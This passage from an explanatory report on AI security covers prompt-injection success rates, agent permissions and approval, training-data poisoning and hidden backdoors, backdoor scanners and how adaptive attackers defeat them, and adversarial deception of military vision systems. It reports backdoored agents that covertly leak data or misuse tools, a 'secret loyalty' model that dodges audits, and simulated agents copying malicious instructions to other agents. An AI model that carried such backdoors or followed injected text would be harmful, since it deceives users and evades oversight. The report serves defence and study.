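No one is known to have lost data through either flaw. The LiteLLM attacks used stolen passwords and ordinary malware, and reached thousands of organisations. A company with a limited security budget should probably secure its keys first. But prompt injection is cheaper to attempt than a supply-chain attack, and it becomes more profitable as agents gain access to more accounts.

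### How often injection works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the largest public test that year, a competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 leading models across 41 scenarios. In these scenarios, the models used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants hid instructions in outside material, such as emails and documents, and had to make the agent misbehave without the user noticing. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

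That is an overall success rate of about 3.2 per cent. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies have since released stronger models. If every model faced every scenario, each combination received about 500 attempts, a much harder test than trying a few known tricks once.

A low rate per attempt can still be a high risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

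1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5 per cent per attempt the chance is 39 per cent, and at 8.5 per cent success is practically certain. To keep the chance below 1 per cent over 100 attempts, the model can fail only about once in 10,000 attempts.

OpenAI has reported roughly that level of resistance to one kind of attack. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives the company's October figures for its GPT-6 Sol model. The model resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks, in which the conflicting instructions come from the user, and 97.13 per cent of indirect attacks, in which they come from outside material. By the same formula, at least one of 100 independent indirect attempts would succeed about 95 per cent of the time.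 Because OpenAI chose its own test attacks, its percentages can't be compared directly with those from the competition.

Real attempts are not independent either. A model that ignores an email once will probably ignore 99 identical copies, so sending the same text repeatedly gives much less than a 63 per cent chance of success. An attacker who can see the results and adjusts the wording may do better than the formula predicts. The competition also produced general strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several families. A criminal could therefore practise privately on one model and send only the best attempts to the real target.

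### What agents should be allowed to do

Since no model resists every injection attempt, the owner of an agent has to limit what a successful one can achieve. The most direct way is to give the agent fewer permissions. LiteLLM's agents could have worked with a token that only let them propose changes. The attacker who stole it could then have proposed a malicious change, but somebody would still have had to accept it.

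At the online shop, the equivalent is an assistant that can look up only the signed-in customer's orders. If it follows a hidden instruction to list everybody's addresses, the database blocks the request. But this restriction also prevents the assistant from helping a customer who placed one order from a personal account and another from a work account. Somebody also has to decide which permissions each task needs, and it's tempting to save time by granting all of them, as LiteLLM's developers apparently did.

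Human approval is the usual safeguard for powers that an agent needs. Its main drawback is the time it takes. If an agent asks for approval 60 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to read properly, its owner spends half an hour a day on them. Most people will soon approve requests without reading them. It makes more sense for the agent to ask only about actions that are hard to undo or that send information outside the company.

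It can be hard to tell which actions those are. In October 2025 Amazon warned of prompt injection flaws in two of its coding tools, Amazon Q and Kiro. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), the tools could run some commands that search files or display text without asking anyone, and a malicious file could exploit this. Invisible characters could also disguise the commands, so a person asked to approve one might not have seen what it did. Ordinary software should therefore generate the approval screen from the exact action, and never from the agent's own description of it, because an agent that has followed an attacker's instructions may describe the action in the attacker's words.

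The third defence is to keep private data away from untrusted text. EchoLeak required a single assistant that could read a stranger's text, access private data and send information out. The shop could have one model read product reviews, with access to nothing else and the ability to return only a category such as "broken" or "late". A second model, which can see orders, would receive the category but not the review. A malicious review could still produce the wrong category, but it couldn't make the second model reveal anyone's address. The shop would lose any detail the categories leave out, such as a customer's explanation that the coat was fine but the box contained someone else's invoice.

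Stopping data from leaving is sometimes easier. Amazon fixed a leak in Amazon Q for Business, its workplace assistant, by no longer displaying links, which protected the data but made the assistant less convenient for employees who used them. Researchers used pop-up windows to get around Lockdown Mode, a restrictive setting for ChatGPT, and reached a user's chat history, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. OpenAI had to patch the flaw in November 2026. A sensible restriction can still fail because of a mistake in the software that applies it.

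### Dots and the connected household

These restrictions are hardest to accept in a personal assistant, because people want it to handle everything. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that keep working after the user closes ChatGPT. At first they required a subscription of at least $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers on its $20 plan (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

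In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do this, it has to find the purchase, read the shop's website and perhaps sign in there. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and that users must approve purchases made through ChatGPT's payment feature.

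Each connected account can enlarge the attack surface in two ways. It may let strangers put text in front of the agent, as anyone can by sending an email or a calendar invitation. It may also hold something worth stealing or let the agent act in the user's name. If a user connects only an email account, an attacker can send a malicious email to try to get at the other emails. If the user connects five accounts that each accept outside text and hold private information, an attack could enter through any of the five and target any of the five, which makes 25 combinations. Some will be useless to an attacker, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of accounts.

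Approving purchases protects the user's money but not necessarily their private information, since an agent can leak a password reset email without buying anything. A Dot also works while its owner is away. An owner who is asleep will see only the finished task in the morning and miss warning signs that someone watching the screen might notice, such as the assistant opening a strange website.

OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). Users could then copy a Dot into a conversation, but strangers could also write to it directly unless OpenAI limits who can reach it. In OpenAI's simulations, agents have already copied malicious instructions into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. The company saw no effects outside the simulated tools, according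 to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI plans to train future models not to spread such text, while outside specialists recommend limiting which agents can write and send things at all.

There is no public evidence that criminals have attacked Dots this way, but the wider release is only days old. A cautious user could give a Dot a separate email account for shopping and not connect their main inbox. The Dot could still find the cheaper television, but it would miss a message showing that the delivery clashes with a dentist's appointment.

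## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Someone who poisons training data can do so months in advance, before the model exists, and without accessing the victim's systems, whereas a criminal who hides instructions in an email has to get them to an agent while it is working. An experiment published in October 2025 undermined researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison because they are trained on so much data.

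### The 250-document experiment

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They normally used about 20 tokens of text for each weight, so the smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. (A token here is a word or part of a word, unlike the access tokens stolen from LiteLLM.)

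The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained an extract from an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The team also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller model sizes and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

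They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

The part in brackets is the same penalty a student model tries to reduce in distillation, here averaged over the tokens. A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the writing had noticeably broken down. Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

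The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. For the largest model, that is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the attack worked about equally well. Bigger models are trained on more clean text, which should dilute the poisoned documents, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects seem roughly to cancel out.

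The attacker's work depends heavily on whether poisoning a model takes a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data. Earlier experiments assumed the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the data. That would be about 155,000 documents of this length for the 13-billion-parameter model, and about 15 million for a model trained on 100 times as much text. If 250 documents are enough for both, the attacker's work stays the same as models grow, while the number of web pages where the documents could be hidden increases.

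The finding also matters to companies that only adapt existing models. Souly and colleagues further trained an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but added examples that taught it to comply when a trigger appeared. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The online shop's thousands of ordinary transcripts may therefore not stop a few hundred bad ones from teaching the assistant to grant a refund when a particular odd phrase appears.

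Still, the main result concerns a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but of little use to a thief. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without first training each model to be a working assistant. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive that training. In a smaller test, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that 250 documents have not been shown to plant anything as complex as a data-stealing routine, especially in a model much larger than 13 billion weights.

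### More harmful behaviour

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous kind of backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of the test requests, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle-sized agent and 13.1 per cent for the smallest.

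The 92.7 per cent figure may overstate reliability, because the agent had 32 chances at each request. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 8 per cent per try would produce about the same figure. As with prompt injection, though, a low success rate per try can still be a high risk.

The later training barely weakened the backdoor. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on general tests and hardly ever issued the command without the trigger, so a buyer running the usual checks would have seen nothing wrong.

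But this attack used far more than 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues switched to a different trigger, the largest model's figure fell from 92.7 to 10.5 per cent. They then cut the poison for that trigger to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the text, and the attack still worked for 1.4 per cent of requests, though they could do only one such run. The experiment shows that a harmful backdoor can survive ordinary later training, but not that a few hundred documents can plant a reliable one.

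Attackers who can poison the later training get stronger results. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents with backdoors that made them leak private information. The triggers worked more than 94 per cent of the time, and the models' scores on an ordinary benchmark fell by less than 1 per cent. *SilentCall* (2026) studies agents that secretly misuse their tools while giving the user the same reply whether or not the trigger is present. There too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples.

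The rule has at least one exception. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a liking for a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, using short answers that seemed unrelated to it. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the number of poisoned examples while keeping their share at 40 per cent made little difference. This may be because a trigger is a small, separate thing to learn, whereas a general attitude has to compete with everything else in the data, but nobody has established this.

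The effect of model size is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with size, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found something closer to the opposite. They poisoned models to prefer one company over a rival, then trained them on clean conversations. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one more than ten times its size kept under 15 per cent. The two teams planted different things, so both results could be right. Neither team tested a model close to the size of those most people use, and training one that large from scratch just to poison it would be extremely expensive.

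### Getting the text into the training data

All of these experimenters put the poison straight into the training data, which a real outsider can't do. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text posted in public comment sections would get through. They ran the test on stored copies of pages, so they never posted anything on a live website. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comments. Software that extracts the text of a page kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplied together:

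0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Only about 0.13 per cent of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, including those that turn out to have no comments. Spammers with automated tools work on that scale, but it would take a sustained campaign. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document experiment but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

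Propaganda has already reached AI training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on. The audit found material from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, and Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese one, along with signs that models had absorbed some of it. This is evidence of exposure, but it doesn't prove that the material was written to influence models, since propagandists have always posted as widely as they can.

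A chatbot can repeat a falsehood it found on the web even if its training data wasn't poisoned. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Developers don't retrain large models that quickly, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching the web. Taking the page down would fix that problem, but it wouldn't remove a falsehood that a model had learned in training.

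### From sabotage to secret loyalty

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, June 2026) describes what an attacker might gain by tampering with a model. The crudest aim is sabotage, which makes the model less capable or more expensive to run. An attacker could also give the model a constant political slant, or a backdoor that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The most ambitious aim is a secret loyalty, in which the model works for one party's interests across a wide range of situations, needs no trigger and conceals what it is doing.

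Banerjee and Aarne expect sabotage and political slant to be fairly easy to find, because they show up whenever someone tests the model. That may be too optimistic about the milder forms. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) pointed out that a model that is slightly less helpful to certain groups of people is much harder to catch than one that stops responding.

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison the first stage of training, but they can't control which pages get through filtering or what the model learns from them. The later stages mostly use private data, so an attacker usually needs to be an insider or to break in. An insider can also study the company's filters and write poisoned data that avoids them. An attacker with deeper access could replace the finished weights with a poisoned copy. Banerjee and Aarne leave out tampering with training code, though they think it quite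 plausible. Former colleagues accuse Tian Keyu of such tampering at ByteDance (see "Sabotage by aggrieved and dismissed staff").

Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers. States have the money and patience for an operation that may fail several times, and could gain a military advantage from it. They have also sabotaged technology before, as with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The fear of being caught restrains them, because the victim might retaliate. Employees rank lower, although a state could recruit one. Senior executives are a special worry because they can often override security controls. Criminals are near the bottom, since ransom and theft pay better for less effort. Because so few cases are known, the ranking depends on judgments about motive and ability, and a single discovery could change it.

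One of their examples is a drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker on the battlefield, then malfunctions or fails to engage the target. An enemy that knew the marker could paint it on its vehicles. Testers who didn't know it would have no reason to show it to the camera, so the drone would pass their tests. An enemy can also deceive a drone through its sensors when its model has no hidden fault (see "Deceiving AI-guided weapons and military vehicles"). Armies train such models largely on their own images, so the attacker would probably need someone inside the army or one of its suppliers.

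The drone is hypothetical, and no public evidence shows that anyone has built one. The paper's opening story is also hypothetical. In it, Chinese spies poison an American coding agent in 2028 so that it slips weaknesses into the software of banks and government agencies. The paper's main real case is from 2025. A security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and Banerjee and Aarne say that DeepSeek's R1 model learned a way around its own safeguards from that text. DeepSeek hasn't published R1's training data, so outsiders can't easily confirm how the model learned it.

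Full secret loyalty is also a projection. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time could not scheme on somebody's behalf, but might soon be able to. Lamerton and Roger have come closest to building such a model, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They trained models of up to 32 billion weights to promote one politician's interests in harmful ways, but only with certain users. The models did this in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and almost never in similar conversations about other politicians.

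This behaviour was much harder to plant than a simple trigger. With the same training method, a model learned to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took a file of about 60,000 conversations. If that gap is typical, the figure of 250 is a poor guide to how much data the worst attacks on the list would need.

### Activists and artists

Some people poison training data openly. Poison Fountain, a campaign that attracted attention in January 2026, asks supporters to store and spread corrupted data and help it get into training sets. According to Red Hot Cyber, the campaign's organisers think AI has spread too far for regulation to work and see sabotage as the only way to stop it. The Backdash's *There reportedly is now a “Poison Fountain” that deliberately feed AI crawlers* describes them as technology insiders who took inspiration from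 the 250-document experiment.

If so, they may have drawn the wrong lesson from it. The experiment planted one narrow response to one phrase, and the models otherwise behaved normally. Poison Fountain wants models to get worse at everything, which is a different problem. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures that kind of damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

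Δ(*ε*) = *P*(poisoned) / *P*(clean) − 1

Here *ε* is the share of the training data that is corrupt. If a clean model has a perplexity of 10 and a poisoned one 10.5, the damage is 5 per cent. The damage depends on *ε*, the size of the model and how long training has run. Because *ε* is a share, a campaign to cause this kind of damage needs more corrupt text as the web grows. To corrupt even 0.1 per cent of 10 trillion tokens, it would need to get about 6 million documents of 1,680 tokens past the filters. There is no good public evidence that Poison Fountain has damaged a commercial model.

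Artists object that companies train image generators on their work without asking or paying. Nightshade, a free tool that computer scientists at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, lets artists alter a picture in ways people can barely see. A model trained on enough of these pictures might produce a handbag when asked for a cow. In the developers' own tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil a leading image generator's response to one chosen word. The developers said they wanted to make unlicensed pictures so costly to use that companies would prefer to pay for a licence.

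In 2025 a team from universities in Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, a program that recognised pictures treated with Nightshade more than 99.9 per cent of the time and could remove most of the changes. A company willing to use such a program could probably train on the pictures anyway. Nightshade may still deter companies that don't want the extra work, and artists lose little by trying it.

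A commenter in *Poison Fountain*, a forum thread from January 2026, saw the campaign as a similar sort of lock, with real data for companies that pay and poison for those that don't. Another replied that the site doesn't read like that and simply describes AI as a threat. The difference matters to bystanders because an artist who uses Nightshade alters only their own pictures, and a company can avoid the harm by not using them. Corrupted text that volunteers spread around the web can end up in anyone's training data, including that of a university or small charity that can't afford good filters. The largest companies, the real target, can best afford to clean it up. People also read the web, and subtly wrong code or medical advice can hurt someone who has never used a chatbot. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* refers in its headline to "a huge risk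 of collateral damage", which seems a fair warning about this kind of campaign.

### Checking where data came from

A provenance check establishes where a piece of data came from and whether anyone has changed it since. It works well against attackers who change what is stored at the web addresses in a published training set. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million pictures, for about $60. That is 40,000 pictures. If whoever compiles the list also records a fingerprint of every picture, people who download the pictures later can reject any that no longer match. They will also reject some harmless pictures, because websites often resize images.

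Fingerprints also protect finished models. If the developer signs the weights, a customer can check that nobody swapped the file in transit. But this only confirms that the file is unchanged, so a model with a backdoor from poisoned training will still pass. Likewise, a record can show that a comment came from a gardening forum, but not why somebody wrote it. Such records are most useful after an attack, when the developer can use them to find everything else from the same source and retrain without it.

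A filter has to be extremely good to stop an attack that needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents. Suppose it catches 999 in every 1,000. To get 250 through, the attacker has to plant 250,000, or about 420 million tokens. That is about 0.0004 per cent of the 100 trillion tokens used to train a hypothetical model described by Banerjee and Aarne. Having to plant 1,000 times as many documents would stop many amateurs, though perhaps not a state. The filter also deletes some clean text by mistake. If it deleted 1 per cent, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

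Filtering is easier in the later stages of training, where there is less data and having a model read it is affordable. Lamerton and Roger asked an AI model to rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each of their training sets were. In the set where one in eight conversations was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. In the set where about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are small, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

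Draganov and colleagues tried to defeat filters and largely succeeded. Their poisoned data survived 11 defences. In one, a model looked for bad examples after receiving a full explanation of the attack, and in another, a model reworded every answer. Developers may therefore have to care more about who produced their data than about how it reads. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording which model wrote each piece of artificial training text, and planting known bad examples to check that nobody has weakened the filters.

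### Searching a finished model

The developer of a free model has probably not released its training data, so the online shop has to examine the model itself. Asking it questions doesn't work well. Lamerton and Roger ran five kinds of question-based test on their disloyal models. Testers who didn't know which politician the model served detected the loyalty in none of the answers, even if they knew what sort of conversation would trigger it. The best test detected it in 17 per cent of answers when testers knew the politician's name.

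Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a better approach for models whose weights are public. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so a scanner gives the model only the markers that normally surround a conversation. This can cause the model to recite pieces of its training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tests suspicious phrases and measures how the model responds. The model tends to process a real trigger separately from the rest of the request, and its answer becomes much more predictable. The scanner doesn't need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger often works too.

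According to AI News (2026), the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed response (88 per cent), and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on it. Microsoft says that the method works less well on backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, and advises using it alongside other defences.

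Suppose the shop thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody has poisoned its free model. If the scanner misses 5 poisoned models in 41 and never flags a clean one, the chance after a clean scan is

(0.01 × 5/41) / (0.01 × 5/41 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0012

or about 1 in 800. That is a worthwhile improvement for the price of a scan. But it assumes that the attacker used the sort of backdoor in Microsoft's tests and did nothing to hide it from the scanner.

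*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much that assumption matters. Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. On two small models, it recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker knew about the method and adapted to it, it recovered none of 16, and in the cases checked the adapted backdoors worked as well as before. The shop therefore couldn't use a clean result to rule out a backdoor planted by a competent opponent.

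Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. For example, a model might misbehave whenever it concludes that the year is 2028, however the user reveals the date. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for such triggers already knowing what the backdoor did, which a real investigator usually won't know. They succeeded with toy examples but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that, on one well-known test model, found phrases close in meaning to the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. An investigator could still use such phrases to decide what to test next.

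Tests can find a backdoor but can't rule one out, because testers can't try every possible trigger and the attacker chooses one they are unlikely to try. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend focusing on what the agent does. Whatever the trigger, a backdoored agent still has to run a command or send data somewhere, so the limits that contain prompt injection work here too. If the shop's payment code refuses refunds over £50, a secret phrase can't make the agent issue a larger one. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest having models from different developers check each other's work, since an attacker would then have to poison both. This helps less if the two developers trained on the same web pages.

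## Deceiving AI-guided weapons and military vehicles

An enemy who wants a backdoor in a military model has to plant it long before the battle (see "Poisoned training data and hidden triggers"). Doing something the model never learned to recognise can be much quicker. Eight US Marines defeated an experimental detection robot this way in a day, partly by using a cardboard box.

Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, produced a robot to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells an account of its testing from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the robot to give it examples of people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected, and all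 of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

A human guard would have been suspicious of a box with giggling coming from it. The robot's sensors were working, but its model had learned what people look like from six days of people walking, so a box or a rolling body didn't resemble its examples closely enough. Specialists call this distributional shift, where the data a model receives in use differs from the data it learned from. The Marines also knew what was in the training data because their squad had supplied it, an advantage that enemies rarely have.

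The story comes from a DARPA official, Phil Root, and includes no figures for how well the robot detected people who simply walked up to it. Scharre said it was a poor guide to what AI could do by 2023, and detectors have improved since. A current one might well recognise a somersaulting Marine, but its developers still can't collect examples of everything an enemy might try.

### Tyres on bombers

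In autumn 2023, satellite pictures showed tyres covering the wings of Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. DroneXL (2024) reports up to 20 tyres on each wing at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained the tyres in 2024 by saying that many computer vision models have trouble recognising a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings (The War Zone, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*). Some observers had thought the tyres were crude armour.

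Some missiles that Ukraine uses, such as the Storm Shadow, carry an infrared camera and compare its picture with stored images of the target. Rubber warms and cools differently from metal, so tyres could break up the target's outline in the picture. According to The War Zone, Russia probably had the same aim when it painted large parts of its Black Sea warships black. Radio jamming doesn't affect this kind of camera, so the defender has few options besides changing how the target looks.

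Nobody has published evidence that the tyres work. Moore's quoted remarks include no test result and no example of a missile that missed. In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones at several Russian air bases, and The Moscow Times (2025) reports that one target was a cargo plane with tyres on its wings. Ukraine's security service said it had hit 41 aircraft, though Meduza's *The impact of ‘Spiderweb’* (2025) judged that Russia had lost far fewer.

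These strikes are a poor test of whether the tyres work. Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* reports that the drones combined AI with human operators, who can recognise a bomber with tyres on it. The AI was also trained on real aircraft at a museum in the Ukrainian city of Poltava, according to UNITED24 Media. A better test would compare the same weapon's results against covered and uncovered aircraft. Even so, Russia no longer builds the Tu-95 bomber, so 40 old tyres would be worth their cost even if they had only a small chance of saving one of these aircraft.

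Moore's main concern was how slowly armies update their models. If users have to wait six months for a model that recognises bombers with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else there the next day. She wanted troops to be able to label new pictures themselves and have the model retrained on them.

### How a weapon finds and follows a target

An opponent can interfere with each step of an AI-guided drone's attack. The drone usually reaches the target area by satellite navigation or under an operator's control. Its camera then takes perhaps 25 pictures a second. In each picture, a detection model draws boxes around likely objects and scores each box, and the software ignores those below a set threshold. A tracker matches the target's box from one picture to the next, and the drone steers to keep the target in the centre.

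| Step | Ways to interfere | Common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the way | Jam satellite signals or send false ones | Motion sensors, or matching the ground below to stored pictures |
| Receiving orders | Jam the radio link | A fibre-optic cable, or on-board guidance |
| Detecting an object | Camouflage, smoke or a printed pattern | A second type of sensor |
| Choosing the target | Put out a decoy | Watch how the object behaves, or ask a person |
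| Following it | Break the line of sight, or move behind something similar | Predict the target's path and search again |

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. A false position signal imitates a navigation satellite, which can be worse because the drone may fly to the wrong place without detecting the error. A satellite receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light, so an apparent delay of one millionth of a second makes the satellite appear 300 metres further away. An opponent can lead a drone gradually off course by adjusting several false signals together.

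A drone can check its satellite position against its own motion sensors, but their small errors grow quickly. If a sensor misreads acceleration by *a*, the position error after *t* seconds is

½*at*²

An error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration puts the drone 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. Many developers therefore use cameras for navigation too. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that DARPA's RACER software drove military vehicles across rough country without satellite navigation or a route mapped in advance. False position signals can't mislead such a vehicle, but it depends more on its cameras and other sensors, which an opponent can also deceive.

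Decoys make a detector recognise something that isn't there. At the Engels-2 air base, Russia painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac next to the real ones. A painted bomber may fool a missile whose sensor captures the base only briefly, but an analyst with a week of satellite pictures will notice that it never moves. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 fighter was no longer enough. A convincing decoy also has to imitate the heat and daily routine of a real aircraft.

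### Patterns designed by computer

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a detection model miss an object or detect one that isn't there. Crews who use tyres and nets are guessing what will confuse the model, but a patch is designed by a computer that tests it against a model. The computer starts with random colours and pastes them onto the vehicles in hundreds of photographs. It then runs the model, works out which colour changes would lower the detection scores, makes those changes and repeats the process.

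A pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next, so the program varies the size, angle and brightness of the patch and tries to lower the score on average. It also has to produce something a printer can print. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, minimised

*S* + 0.01*N* + 2.5*V*

where *S* is the highest score the detector gives anything in the picture, *N* is a penalty for colours that printers can't reproduce and *V* is a penalty for abrupt changes of colour. Without the last penalty, the program may rely on fine detail that a camera 60 metres up can't pick out.

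The team then tested printed patches on real cars, using one design on the roof and another made of strips on the ground around the car. They filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The patches lowered the detector's average score by between 25 and 80 per cent, depending on the car, the light and the design. The strips had worked better than the roof patch in computer tests but did worse outdoors. On a white car parked in the sun, the roof patch cut the score by about 70 per cent and the strips by only 25 per cent.

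These results overstate the attack's effectiveness. The researchers had full access to the detector and designed each patch using photographs of the same street or car park, taken from the same height. They also didn't print a random pattern for comparison. In the computer tests, random patterns had lowered scores by 29 per cent in the street and 51 per cent in the car park, so some of the outdoor effect may have come from covering part of the roof.

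Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found much the same in their own computer tests. An optimised roof patch cut the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 6 per cent, while a random patch cut it to 20 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the drop therefore did not depend on the optimised pattern, although Woo and Lee conclude that the pattern caused most of the damage. They reprint their outdoor results from Du and colleagues, so the two papers rely on a single field test.

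### When the patches went outdoors

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the most discouraging result for attackers. On a desert property in California, the researchers attached patches 1.2 metres square to a Jeep and laid others along its route. A drone filmed the Jeep in 22 sequences, mostly from about 120 metres up. The researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, although a patch did work when they added it digitally to the same desert pictures.

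The patches most likely failed because they were printed much smaller than designed. The researchers had designed some of them on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide would have measured 48 metres across. They printed it at a fortieth of that width. Even in computer tests, shrinking a patch by about a tenth cancelled its effect. They had trained only one of their eight patches to cope with changes in size, while Du and colleagues had trained all of theirs to match the printed size. The desert test shows how easily a patch fails, but a better-prepared attacker would probably have done better.

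Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the colours that their own printer could produce and designed patches using only those. They stuck the printed patches on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to between about 20 and 50 metres. None of 21 attempts succeeded. With no successes in *n* attempts, the highest success rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is

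1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

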